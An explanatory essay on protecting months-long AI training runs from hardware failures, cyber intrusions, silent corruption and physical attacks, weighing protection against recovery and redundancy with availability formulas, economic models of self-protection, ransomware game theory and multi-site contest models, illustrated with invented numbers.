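# Protection or recovery: how to defend long AI training runs against disruption

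## What does it mean to protect a training run, duplicate it or restore it?

A training run is the continuous computation, often lasting months, that produces an AI model. At the frontier, a run uses tens of thousands of processors. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, projects a cost of more than $1 billion per model by 2027. An owner who fears an interruption, whether from a burnt-out chip or a hostile state, can pay for guards, hardened buildings and cyber defence to make a successful attack less likely, or for saved copies, spare machines and practised repair to limit the damage if one succeeds. Both come out of the same budget, and the right split depends on how a run works and what can go wrong with it.

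### The machinery of a run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one of Meta's training runs in unusual detail. Meta trained its largest model of that year on up to 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each server held eight GPUs, each rack held two servers, and each pod held 192 racks. One data-centre building housed eight pods, more than the run needed. Another 7,500 servers stored the model's state whenever the run saved it. Because the GPUs start, pause and stop together, the data centre's power demand could jump or drop by tens of megawatts at once, which strained the grid.

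Working in step also makes a run fragile. Training is a long series of small corrections to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model is too large for one chip, so Meta split each copy across a group of 128 GPUs and ran 128 groups in parallel, each on different text. After every step, the groups combine their corrections into a single update, which they all need before they can continue. If one GPU fails, its group cannot finish its share and the other 127 groups must wait. Meta's engineers noted that a single GPU failure may force a restart of the entire job.

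Failures also become more frequent as a cluster grows. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) gives a cluster's mean time between failures as that of a single chip divided by the number of chips. Epoch AI derives a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours from Meta's figures. At that rate, a single chip would fail about once every six years, while a cluster would have a failure about every three hours with 16,384 chips, every half hour with 100,000 and every three minutes with a million.

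A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and of the optimizer state (the running statistics used to calculate the model's next update), and it keeps a run from having to start over after each failure. The operator replaces or restarts the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. There is a formula for how often to save. The usual measure of how well a run copes with failures is goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps. By a similar measure, useful time over elapsed time, Meta stayed above 90 per cent in a 54-day stretch with 466 interruptions, 419 of them unplanned, which means it lost less than 17 minutes per interruption on average.

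### Three things to buy

Protection is spending that lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Examples are a bicycle lock and a data centre's guards, thick walls and network defences. Fortification is the physical part of protection. Redundancy is duplicate capacity or data that lets a system carry on when a part fails. Cars, for example, have two brake circuits so that the driver can still stop if one leaks. Recovery means restoring a system after damage, as when someone replaces a water-damaged phone and reloads the photographs from a backup. Spending on recovery lowers the loss from each successful attack but does not stop attacks.

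The drowned phone also shows that redundancy and recovery overlap. The backup is a duplicate, but it only made the replacement phone useful and did not keep the original working. Training clusters have similar cases. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a few checked machines on standby. The run still stops when a server dies, but in tests at a scale of 16,384 GPUs the standbys made recovery up to 10.87 times faster.

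Engineers compare these purchases through availability, the fraction of time in which a system works:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

Mean time between failures (MTBF) here means the average working time before something breaks, which many authors call mean time to failure. MTTR is the mean time to repair. Protection lengthens MTBF because fewer attacks get through, and redundancy lengthens it because a part can fail without stopping the whole run. Recovery shortens MTTR.

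Halving the repair time raises availability exactly as much as doubling the time between failures. Availability is MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR). Halving MTTR gives MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR/2), which equals 2 × MTBF / (2 × MTBF + MTTR), the same result as doubling MTBF and leaving MTTR unchanged.

Two figures in Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Leto*, a paper on fast restarts, make the point concrete. They cite a projection of 0.23 hours, or 828 seconds, between failures for a job on 131,072 GPUs. On a far smaller cluster of 64 GPUs they measured a recovery of 88 seconds, of which 53 went on repeating lost work. Joining the two is only an illustration, as a huge cluster may well take longer to restart. It gives an availability of 828/916, or 90.4 per cent. With repair in 44 seconds the figure rises to 828/872, or 95.0 per cent. With repair still at 88 seconds but failures half as frequent, it is 1,656/1,744,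 again 95.0 per cent. (Kim and colleagues themselves put the loss at 10.6 per cent, not 9.6, because they divide 88 by 828 directly, a common shortcut when repairs are short.)

The equality covers benefit but not cost. For accidental failures, speeding up repair often costs less than making failures rarer. An operator can do little to make a chip last twice as long. Kim and colleagues, however, cut recovery times by a factor of 3.6 to 6.5 compared with the best checkpointing systems they tested, at least for failures that leave the hardware usable.

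### Recovery as a design principle

Recovery-oriented computing, a joint Berkeley and Stanford programme, turned this arithmetic into a way of building systems. David Patterson and Armando Fox led it from 2001 to 2006, according to Fox's project page, *Recovery-Oriented Computing (ROC)*. Brown and Patterson (2001) made the opening case in *Embracing Failure*. They rejected, for internet services, the assumptions of reliable-computer builders that they could drive failure rates close to zero, foresee how a system would fail, and make repairs without mistakes. Internet services mixed cheap hardware with software that changed weekly, and they relied on tired human operators. Brown and Patterson asked designers to treat failure as normal and to make fast repair a central part of the system. They meant this to complement redundancy, which recovery needs anyway. They also worried that recovery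 code often fails when it is needed because it is hard to test, so they proposed rehearsing it regularly on the live system, with fire drills for staff.

Another argument for recovery is that it is easier to measure. Candea, Cutler and Fox pointed out in *Improving Availability with Recursive Microreboots* (2004) that a customer can time a repair directly but would need many system-years of operation to check a manufacturer's claim about time between failures. Averages also don't show how people experience an outage. In *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing* (2002), Fox compared a 280-minute outage at eBay with a six-minute outage every week. The total downtime over a year is similar, but only the long outage makes the news.

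Candea and colleagues contrasted Californian engineers, who must build to withstand earthquakes because nobody can put a fallen building back up in time, with software engineers, who can let a program collapse and replace it within milliseconds. An AI training run resembles both cases. Its state is data, which anyone can copy, but its chips, transformers and cooling plant, like a fallen building, can't be replaced in time. They also observed that internet services handle large numbers of short tasks, so a crash destroys very little work. A training run is one enormous task, and only checkpoints limit how much of it a crash destroys.

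### Four kinds of disruption

The formula treats every failure as a period of downtime followed by a return to normal. That is a fair description of some disruptions but badly wrong for others, so it helps to sort them by what the owner loses.

The case for relying on recovery is close to its strongest for accidental hardware failures, which are routine and delay work but only occasionally destroy a component. Over three months at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 38,236 failures that produced an error message or exit code and 5,948 that did not, such as jobs that hung. Engineers detected the first kind in about a minute and traced them within two to fifteen minutes, while one hang took more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually. Even so, a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs reached up to 97 per cent productive time.

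When a fire, storm, long power failure or military attack (such as the strikes on data centres in the Gulf) causes the physical loss of a site, the owner loses equipment that takes months to replace and any data with no copy elsewhere. Some of the systems that Kim and colleagues describe speed up recovery by keeping checkpoints in the memory of other machines in the same cluster, but those copies would be lost with the site. Epoch AI is generally unworried about hardware failure, but it leaves such catastrophes out of its calculations and notes that they call for checkpoints in remote storage. A remote copy protects only the data, and the owner still needs somewhere to load it.

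An overt cyber outage is an intrusion that visibly stops the run by locking or shutting down the systems that control it. The chips usually survive, but every machine in the cluster depends on the same scheduler, storage and network, so a single intrusion can stop them all, including the spares. This is called a common-mode failure because one cause disables all the duplicates at once. The operator loses time at first, and also loses data if the intruder reaches the checkpoints. Ten copies of a checkpoint protect against this no better than one if the same administrator password controls them all. The operator may also have some doubt about the model until they establish what the intruder touched.

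Silent corruption is damage that does not stop the run and that the operator notices only later. The documented cases come from faulty chips that return wrong results without raising an error. Wan and colleagues explain that lock-step training spreads the harm because one machine's corrupted correction enters the combined update and so reaches every copy of the model. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind one such fault. Meta attributed six of its 419 unplanned interruptions to silent corruption, but that count includes only the cases that somebody caught.

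According to *TrainSDC* (2026), some errors fade as training proceeds while others bias later updates and do lasting damage, and the size of the initial disturbance is a poor guide to which will happen. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports experiments on defective production hardware in which the training loss, the error score engineers watch, stayed much the same while the weights drifted from their correct values. Most models fine-tuned on the defective machines performed about as well as those from a healthy one, but on a few machines the loss spiked during fine-tuning, and in some cases the weights were unusable.

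In this case the owner loses trust in the model, even though availability may stay at 100 per cent throughout. Checkpoints help only if one of them predates the damage, so the loss depends on the detection delay, the time between the damage and its discovery. A fault found after three weeks may spoil three weeks of work and every checkpoint saved in that time. None of these studies concerns sabotage, but a saboteur who could cause the same effect on purpose would presumably look for errors that last, whereas a defective chip's errors may or may not last.

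### How an attack differs from an accident

*Programming Satan’s Computer*, by Anderson and Needham, describes designing security protocols as programming a machine that gives answers "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier contrasts this with Murphy's computer, which suffers only random faults. Except for the faults researchers injected deliberately, all the failure rates quoted above reflect random faults. These rates are poor predictors of what an attacker would do, because an attacker controls three things that are otherwise left to chance.

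An attacker can choose when to strike. Standard checkpoint calculations assume that a failure is equally likely at any moment, so on average it destroys half the work done between two saves. An attacker who strikes just before a save destroys nearly all of it. The attacker's patience matters more than this choice of moment between saves. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker who acts only on days when the chance of success exceeds some threshold. The more patient the attacker, the higher the success rate the defender will face, and the defender can't learn the threshold from records of past accidents.

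The attacker also picks the target, and may know more about it than the defender expects. In a worked example, Brown and Cox give an attacker two plans, A with a 30 per cent chance of success and B with 60 per cent. Either would kill a million people at an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for each of the two. Conventional risk analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, so the defender protects against B alone. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, defending against B alone saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) similarly found, in *Nature plays with dice*, that a defender with several sites should concentrate the budget where it has the greatest effect when the threat is chance, but spread it to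 reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary.

Duplicates also protect less against an attacker, who can choose what to target, than against random failures. In one of Epoch AI's examples, keeping three copies of the training state instead of two makes the loss of all copies about four million times rarer. That figure depends on the copies failing independently, but an attacker looks for something they have in common, so that one attack could destroy them all.

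A defence that relies on protection alone also has to stop every attempt. The Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* quotes the statement the IRA issued after its bomb failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton in 1984: "we only have to be lucky once." To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a defence stops 95 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, although real attempts are not, since both sides learn. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent, over ten attempts and 64 per cent over twenty.

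Recovery limits what an attacker gains from one success. If the run is back within an hour, each successful attack delays it by only an hour, so the attacker must succeed many times to cause serious delay. Recovery also depends less on guessing the attacker's plan. Brown and Patterson wanted repair mechanisms to make as few assumptions as possible about what had gone wrong, and a checkpoint loads the same way after a burst pipe as after a bomb. These advantages last only while the attacker can't reach the means of repair. An attacker who understands the system may target the backups and spare machines first, and then the defender no longer has sole control over the repair time in the availability formula.

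## How should a budget be split between preventing attacks and limiting their damage?

Economists have long studied this choice, mostly for risks such as burglary, fire and illness. In 1972 Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished two ways to deal with a possible loss besides buying insurance: self-protection, which lowers the probability of the loss, as a burglar alarm does, and self-insurance, which lowers its size, as a sprinkler does in a fire. For a training run, protection is self-protection, while self-insurance includes recovery and any redundancy that limits the damage from a successful attack.

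Ehrlich and Becker also considered market insurance. Courbage (2001), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice*, summarises their finding that market insurance and self-insurance are substitutes, while market insurance and self-protection can be complements. A backup and an insurance policy both cost money whatever happens and help only after a loss, so an owner with a generous policy has less use for a backup. Guards make a loss less likely, which can make each dollar of cover cheaper. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, Ehrlich and Yong Yin explain that whether insurance and self-protection are complements depends on whether insurers monitor self-protection and reward it with lower premiums. If they don't, the insured owner pays for the guards and the insurer gets most of the benefit.

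*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion* (Dionne and Eeckhoudt, 1984) showed that greater risk aversion raises spending on limiting damage (self-insurance) but does not necessarily raise spending on preventing attacks (self-protection), because prevention costs money even when an attack succeeds. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives the example of someone who has 200, faces a 65 per cent chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35 per cent. The average outcome is 135 and the variance is the same whether or not they pay, but paying lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, so people who particularly dislike very bad outcomes will choose not to pay.

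Suppose the same 30 went to recovery instead, and cut the loss from 100 to about 54 while leaving its probability at 65 per cent. The average is again 135, but the worst outcome improves to 116, so anyone who dislikes risk would accept this spending.

Peter also reports a partial solution to the puzzle, which Jullien, Salanié and Salanié published in 1999. Greater risk aversion does increase self-protection if the loss is unlikely enough, although the cut-off depends on the owner's preferences and is hard to pin down. An owner can therefore mostly ignore the puzzle if they think a ruinous attack is improbable. But if they expect a determined state to get through sooner or later, they have a reason to lean towards recovery that doesn't depend on average losses.

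### The rule for a fixed budget

It is easier to begin with an owner who cares only about the average. The owner has a budget B and spends x on protection and y on recovery, so x + y = B. An attack succeeds with probability p(x) and then costs L(y). The owner wants to make the expected loss as small as possible:

expected loss = p(x) × L(y)

At the best split, moving a dollar from one side to the other gains nothing. Unless one side should get the whole budget, this means that

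−p′(x) / p(x) = −L′(y) / L(y)

where the dash marks the change in each factor per extra dollar. In words, the last dollar on each side cuts its own factor by the same percentage. It is the percentage that counts, so halving a 2 per cent chance of disaster is worth exactly as much as halving the damage, even though the first looks like a change of a single point.

The value of the run also cancels out of the condition. If that value doubles, L and L′ both double and the split doesn't change. A more valuable run justifies a bigger budget, but its higher value alone doesn't justify spending a larger share on prevention.

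An illustration with invented numbers needs a formula for each factor. For the probability, take p = A / (A + x), where A is the effort that the attacker puts in, measured in the same money. This is a simple contest success function, a formula that turns attack effort and defence effort into a probability that the attack succeeds. With no protection every attack succeeds, and with x equal to A half of them do. For the damage, take L to be proportional to k / (k + y), so that k is the amount of recovery spending that halves the loss. The best split is then

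x = (B + k − A) / 2

With a budget of $60 million, k = 10 and A = 30, the owner should spend $20 million on protection and $40 million on recovery. Attacks then succeed 60 per cent of the time, and each successful attack does 20 per cent of the damage it would have done without recovery spending, so the expected loss is 12 per cent of what it would be with no spending on either. Spending the whole budget on protection would leave 33 per cent of the loss, and spending it all on recovery would leave 14 per cent. The last million spent on protection cuts the success rate by 2 per cent, and the last million spent on recovery cuts the damage per successful attack by the same proportion, as the rule requires.

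Recovery takes the larger share because the first 10 million spent on it halves the damage, whereas it takes 30 million of protection to halve the attacker's chances. Each extra dollar of attack effort moves 50 cents from protection to recovery. Above A = 70, all the money goes to recovery, because a dollar spent on guards hardly affects the odds against an attacker of that size. Spending everything on protection makes sense only if recovery is so poor that k is 90 or more.

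At the best split of a $60 million budget, another $1 million would lower the expected loss by 0.24% of what an attack would cost with no protection or recovery. The extra spending therefore pays for itself only if that cost is more than about $417 million.

The smooth shift from guards to recovery depends on the formula for p. The general version raises both efforts to a power m, called the contest intensity, which gives p = A^m / (A^m + x^m). A higher m makes the side that spends more likelier to win. The illustration used m = 1. With m = 2 and everything else unchanged, the owner should spend about 39 on protection and 21 on recovery, and the expected loss is again 0.12. But if the attacker's effort rises above 35, the best amount of protection drops from 35 to zero, because a defence clearly weaker than the attack now achieves almost nothing. Equal percentages are also no longer a safe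 guide. With A = 30, they also occur with about 8 on protection, where the expected loss is 0.15, slightly worse than with no protection. An owner who faces this kind of contest should compare the expected losses of the candidate splits directly, including all protection and all recovery, and avoid spending only a little on protection.

Nobody has measured m or k for attacks on data centres the way engineers have measured chip failures. An owner can use the formulas to see which estimates matter, but the estimates have to come from elsewhere.

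### When the attacker responds

So far A has been a fixed number. A strategic attacker looks at the defences first and then decides how much to invest. Suppose that this attacker values success at exactly what the owner loses, L, and chooses A to maximise the expected gain minus the effort, A / (A + x) × L − A. The best choice is

A = √(xL) − x

which falls to zero when x reaches L. At that point the cheapest worthwhile attack costs more than it can bring in, and the attacker gives up. Recovery therefore makes deterrence cheaper, because it lowers the L that protection has to match.

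Suppose the owner spends 25 on protection. If a successful attack costs the owner L = 100, the attacker invests 25 and succeeds half the time, for an expected loss of 50. If recovery has already cut L to 36, the attacker invests only 5 and succeeds one time in six, for an expected loss of 6. Of this reduction of 44, 32 comes from the smaller L, which would have lowered the expected loss to 18 even if the attacker had kept investing 25. The other 12 comes from the attacker investing less. These figures exclude the cost of cutting L, so this recovery programme is worth buying only if it costs less than 44.

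An owner who can choose how much to spend on protection would also spend less when recovery lowers L. The sum of expected loss and protection spending is lowest when x is a quarter of L, which makes the total three quarters of L. The owner would therefore spend 25 on protection if L were 100, but only 9 if L were 36. Recovery makes a given amount of protection more of a deterrent, but it also makes a large amount less worthwhile. Each dollar that recovery takes off L saves the owner 75 cents in total. Deterring attacks completely costs L, so an owner who cares only about the average outcome would rather tolerate some attacks, although one who fears the worst case might still pay for full deterrence.

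The next table again uses the fixed budget of 60, with k = 10 and a loss of 100 when there is no recovery. It compares three invented attackers. The first invests 30 whatever the owner does. The second values a successful attack at the amount the owner loses from it. The third wants something worth 100 to them, and recovery does not reduce that value.

| Protection | Recovery | Loss per successful attack | Expected loss: fixed effort | Expected loss: attacker values the owner's loss | Expected loss: fixed prize |
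|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| 0 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Splitting the budget of 60 between protection and recovery can deter the second attacker, but neither can do so alone. Any split with between 20 and 50 on protection leaves nothing worth attacking for. Spending all 60 on protection still leaves the attacker 100 to gain from success, and spending all 60 on recovery leaves the run unprotected. The zeros in the table would no longer hold if this attacker valued success at more than about 1.2 times the owner's loss, because no split of 60 would then deter it. Spending 20 on protection and 40 on recovery is best or nearly best in all three columns, so an owner who doesn't know what the attacker wants could still choose it.

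Whether an attacker values what the defender loses depends on the attacker. A saboteur who wants to slow a rival down gains roughly the time the owner loses, so quick recovery removes most of the prize. A government that fears the finished model may value a month's delay far more than the owner loses from it, which makes it less certain that resilient runs would deter states. Someone who wants a spectacle gets it from the explosion, however quickly training resumes elsewhere. In the earlier example, an attacker with a fixed prize of 100 would still invest 25 after recovery had cut the owner's loss to 36, and the expected loss would be 18 instead of 6.

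### Ransomware as a test case

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. It is a good case for studying whether the ability to recover deters attacks, because victims will pay no more than getting their files back is worth to them, and a backup lowers that amount.

In *On the Economics of Ransomware*, Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017) built what they believed to be the first game-theoretic model of ransomware. Many organisations each choose a level of backup effort b, and one attacker chooses how hard to attack and how large a ransom to demand. The probability of infection is attack effort divided by the sum of attack effort and a constant. This is nearly the same form as the formula above, but the constant is fixed, so the organisations can't buy protection. More frequent backups leave less unsaved work to lose. If L is the permanent data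 loss at one unit of backup effort, the loss at effort b is L/b, and a victim pays whenever the ransom is no higher than that. In this model, backups don't reduce the loss from business interruption, which the victim suffers whether or not it pays.

In a numerical example with 100 identical organisations, the attacker gave up when backing up cost less than half its baseline price, because the ransoms victims would agree to pay no longer covered the cost of developing and spreading the ransomware. Between half the baseline price and the full price, the organisations as a group would still have gained by backing up enough to keep the attacker away, but each one saved money by backing up less, so the attacks went ahead. Above the baseline price, deterring the attacker would have cost even the group as a whole more than it saved.

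Firms underinvest in backups because those that expect to pay a modest ransom lose the same amount however good their backups are. They back up only as much as they would against ordinary disk failures. The attacker's decision depends on what the whole population of firms would pay, and one careful firm barely changes that. Laszka and colleagues found a gap between individual and collective choices at every degree of short-sightedness they tried, so procrastination can't be the whole explanation. The owner of a frontier training run is better placed, because an attacker who singles out that owner responds only to the owner's recovery plans, and the owner keeps most of the deterrent benefit.

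*Deterrence, Backup, or Insurance* (Yin, Sarabi and Liu, 2023) models a defender who can spend on both preventing attacks and limiting their damage. The paper calls protection "deterrence", although attacks cost the attacker nothing in the model, so the attacker always tries. After a successful attack, the defender can pay the ransom at once or first try to restore the data. Restoring takes time, which has a cost, and if it fails, the defender pays the ransom anyway. The attacker knows all of this when it sets the ransom, and the two sides do not bargain.

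A simplified example, with a victim who cares only about average losses, shows how an attacker sets the ransom. Suppose the data are worth 100, an attempt to restore them costs 30 in delay, and one attempt in four fails. The victim then expects restoration to cost 30 plus a quarter of the ransom, so it will immediately pay any ransom up to 40. The attacker asks for 40, because a demand for 100 would succeed only one time in four and bring in 25 on average. If an attempt cost only 10, the victim would immediately pay no more than about 13, so the attacker would do better to demand 100 and hope the restoration failed. If an attempt cost 80, the victim would pay the full 100 without trying to restore the data, and the money spent on the backup would have been wasted.

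Yin and colleagues found the same three outcomes for risk-averse defenders. The outcome in which the victim restores the data was by far the rarest, and it required low recovery costs and fairly low risk aversion. Defenders invested most in backups in the middle case, where the backup lowers the ransom but is never used. Incidents that Yin and colleagues mention match or nearly match all three outcomes. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid $4.4 million almost immediately. Fujifilm restored its network from backups. The city of Atlanta refused to pay $52,000 and eventually spent $2.6 million on rebuilding its systems. In the model, the cost of resuming operations decided the outcome, and that cost is very high for a training run with an idle cluster. An owner who has perfect copies but can't restart quickly is close to the position of the victim who pays at once.

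Their second model adds an insurer and supports Ehrlich and Becker's prediction about substitutes. Insured defenders spent less on protection and almost abandoned backups, even though the insurer covered nearly the whole cost of both through a discount on the premium. This benefited the attacker. An AI developer who insures a training run might be tempted to make the same cuts, even though a payout can't restore the lost months of training.

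It is unclear how closely actual victims behave like those in the models. Laszka and colleagues compare two surveys from 2016 and 2017. In one, 70 per cent of executives whose organisations had reported attacks said that someone had paid a ransom. In the other, 96 per cent of victims had not paid, though the respondents were not described.

Criminals have also got around backups by stealing data. Li and Liao (2021) compared ordinary ransomware with versions in which the attacker also copies the data and either threatens to publish them or sells them. In their analysis, both were generally more profitable than ordinary ransomware. Backups can remove the incentive for ordinary ransomware, but may not do so when the attacker can sell the data. The stolen data are the fixed prize in the table's last column. For a training run, the equivalent is theft of the weights, which better recovery does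 not make less attractive.

Yin and colleagues' study of extortion also leaves out attackers who only want to destroy, such as whoever released NotPetya in 2017, a program that looked like ransomware but was built to cause damage. Someone sabotaging a training run would probably belong in that group. Saboteurs don't collect a ransom that depends on how much the victim stands to lose, so the finding that backups deter attacks applies to them only to the extent that they want to cause a lasting delay and can see that the attack won't do so.

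### If the attacker reaches the backups too

Both ransomware models allow for backups that fail, but they tie the failure rate to spending. In Yin and colleagues' model, restoration is less likely to fail as backup effort rises. Laszka and colleagues note that their variable b could also represent the sophistication of backups, such as keeping copies on machines with no network connection, which makes the copies more likely to survive. But in practice, an owner can spend heavily on recovery without making the recovery system any harder to attack.

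The budget rule can account for this. Let q be the chance that a successful attack also destroys the means of recovery, and suppose extra recovery spending does not change q. A successful attack then does full damage with probability q and reduced damage otherwise, so L is proportional to q + (1 − q) × k / (k + y). The numbers are again invented for illustration. With the earlier inputs (B = 60, k = 10, A = 30), the best splits are as follows.

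| Chance that the attack also reaches the means of recovery | Protection | Recovery | Expected loss, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 35 | 25 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 13 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 60 | 0 | 0.33 |

A one-in-five chance that a successful intruder can reach the backups is enough to reverse the best split between protection and recovery, and at nine in ten recovery is not worth paying for at all. Before adding another copy, an owner should therefore ask whether an intruder could reach the existing ones. Separate credentials or an offline copy lower this chance, q, which can reduce the expected loss more than raising y. With the original split of 20 and 40, a q of 0.2 gives an expected loss of 0.22. Isolating the backups completely would reduce that loss by 0.10, while moving money to protection would reduce it by only 0.02.

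The same arithmetic applies to irreversible harm. If a fifth of the damage from an attack is permanent (a stolen secret, say, or a death), q can stand for that fifth and the results are unchanged. However, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph about AI agents in finance, proves that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action, so its conclusion is not very surprising. It also concerns an owner who sets a limit on the worst losses, whereas the budget rule minimises the average loss. The two results are reasonably compatible. Recovery can lower the average loss even when some of the harm is permanent, but it can't bring the permanent part under a limit, so an owner with such a limit must first buy enough protection to meet it.

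### Waiting to see where attacks come

All these calculations assume that the owner knows which attacks to expect. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) asked how much a defender loses by not knowing this and instead reinforcing whatever attackers target. Their question is about where to direct protection, but the answer depends on recovery.

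The model represents a system as a network of steps that an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and moving from there to a database. The defender spreads a fixed budget over the steps, and each dollar spent on a step raises the attacker's cost of using it. A proactive defender knows the whole network beforehand and commits to the best fixed allocation. A reactive defender starts with no knowledge. After each attack, it shifts some of the budget towards the steps that the attacker used, giving more to those that are easier to defend. It also considers earlier attacks to avoid overreacting to the latest one. The attacker can see every allocation before acting and need not be rational.

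Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against the reactive defender converges to its average profit against the best fixed defence. The reactive defender can do better when the proactive one has misjudged what the attacker wants. In one of their examples, several targets are equally exposed, but only one is valuable to the attacker. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly and wastes most of it, while the reactive defender learns which one it is from the attacks.

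The result holds only if the defender can survive a number of attacks, move the budget around without penalty, and observe the attacks that occur. Frontier training meets these conditions unevenly. Security staff can switch from one problem to another within a day, but money already spent on a blast wall can't be moved to network monitoring. The defender doesn't see silent corruption when it happens, and so learns nothing from it until somebody notices.

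Recovery allows a run to survive an intrusion. If the owner can restore the run each time, they still suffer a loss, but they also learn where attackers strike. They can therefore start with modest protection and strengthen it in those places. Barth and colleagues say this kind of reactive defence is unsuitable against catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round in which to use the lesson.

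Their guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful, because it limits the attacker's extra average profit per attack to an amount that shrinks as attacks accumulate. For example, in a system with 100 possible steps, all equally hard to defend, the limit after ten attacks is slightly more than the whole defence budget, which is no guarantee at all. After 1,000 attacks it is about 5 per cent of the budget. A defender can learn from phishing messages and password guesses, which arrive in the thousands during a run that lasts months. Bombs and carefully planned sabotage are too rare to learn from in this way, so the owner has to decide how to defend against them before the first one comes.

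## When are several sites safer than one well-defended site?

An owner planning for such attacks can build one strong site or several weaker ones. The right choice depends mostly on how many of the sites the run needs. If any one site could finish the run alone, the sites form a parallel system, and each extra site is one more the attacker must destroy. In a series system, the loss of any site stops the run, so each extra site gives the attacker another way to succeed. A k-of-N system lies between the two and works as long as at least k of its N sites survive.

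### When one surviving site is enough

*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) presents the basic model. A defender and an attacker each have a fixed budget. The defender buys a number of identical elements and spends the rest of its budget on protecting them. The attacker chooses how many elements to attack and divides its budget evenly among them. A contest success function gives the chance that each attacked element is lost, and the damage is the demand that the surviving elements can't meet.

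Suppose the owner has a budget B, each site costs f, and the attacker has A to spend. With N sites, each gets protection worth (B − fN)/N. An attacker who must destroy them all has no reason to spare any, so each faces an attack of A/N. The two Ns cancel, and the chance of losing any one site is

v = A^m / (A^m + (B − fN)^m)

where m is the contest intensity. The chance of losing them all is v^N. The next table uses invented inputs: a budget of 10, an attacker with 8, and a price of 1 per site.

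| Sites | Losing a given site, m = 1 | Losing all, m = 1 | Losing a given site, m = 3 | Losing all, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.088 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.088 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Each new site adds a contest that the attacker must win, but it also takes 1 from the money that protects all the sites. With m = 1, losing that money has only a mild effect. Going from one site to six cuts total protection from 9 to 4, but raises the chance of losing a given site only from 0.47 to 0.67, and the attacker needs six successes instead of one. Six sites are best, though five are practically as good. With m = 3, the side that spends less loses much more often. The attacker outspends the owner from the third site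 onwards, so the chance of losing each site climbs steeply, and three sites are best.

The price of a site matters just as much. With m = 1, a second site stops being worthwhile once each site costs more than about 3.6, or a little over a third of the budget. A data centre that can carry a whole frontier run costs far more than its guards and firewalls, so few owners could justify building one just as a spare. But a developer that already runs a second centre for other work pays only to make it ready to take over.

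Extra sites can also raise the risk if they are built too early. *Defence Resource Distribution Between Protection and Redundancy for Constant Resource Stockpiling Pace* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models a contest in which both sides accumulate resources steadily and the attack may come at any moment. Building new elements from the start leaves the system highly vulnerable early on, and waiting to build can lower the total risk. The illustration shows the same effect. When both sides have only a quarter of their eventual budgets (2.5 and 2), a second site raises the chance of total loss from 0.57 to 0.64, because it uses up most of the money for protection. With the full budgets, a second site lowers the chance from 0.47 to 0.25.

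The table assumes a single attack on intact sites. *Parallel systems under two sequential attacks with contest intensity variation* (Levitin and Hausken, 2013) models an attacker that can divide its resources between two attacks and may hit only some of the elements in the first. To see why this could matter, suppose that in the two-site case with m = 1, the attacker spends half its effort in each of two waves and the first wave leaves the protection intact. If it attacks both sites equally in both waves, the chance of total loss rises from 0.25 to 0.31. If it checks the results after the first wave and concentrates the second on whatever is still standing, the chance is 0.38.

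Accidents can help an attacker in a similar way. Levitin and Hausken model a system that faces both accidents and attacks in *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts*. The defender can choose either general protection or separate protection against each hazard. In the six-site case with m = 1, suppose that one site burns down before the attack. The owner loses that site's protection, and the attacker can divide the same effort among five sites. The chance of losing everything doubles, from 0.088 to 0.175.

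An owner can also try to mislead the attacker. In *Intelligence and impact contests in systems with redundancy*, the defender can set up decoys, leave some real elements unprotected, and spend money on counter-intelligence. An attacker who wins the intelligence contest ignores the decoys and destroys the unprotected elements with almost no effort. A convincing fake of a large data centre would be hard to build, but an owner with several real ones might hide which one hosts the run.

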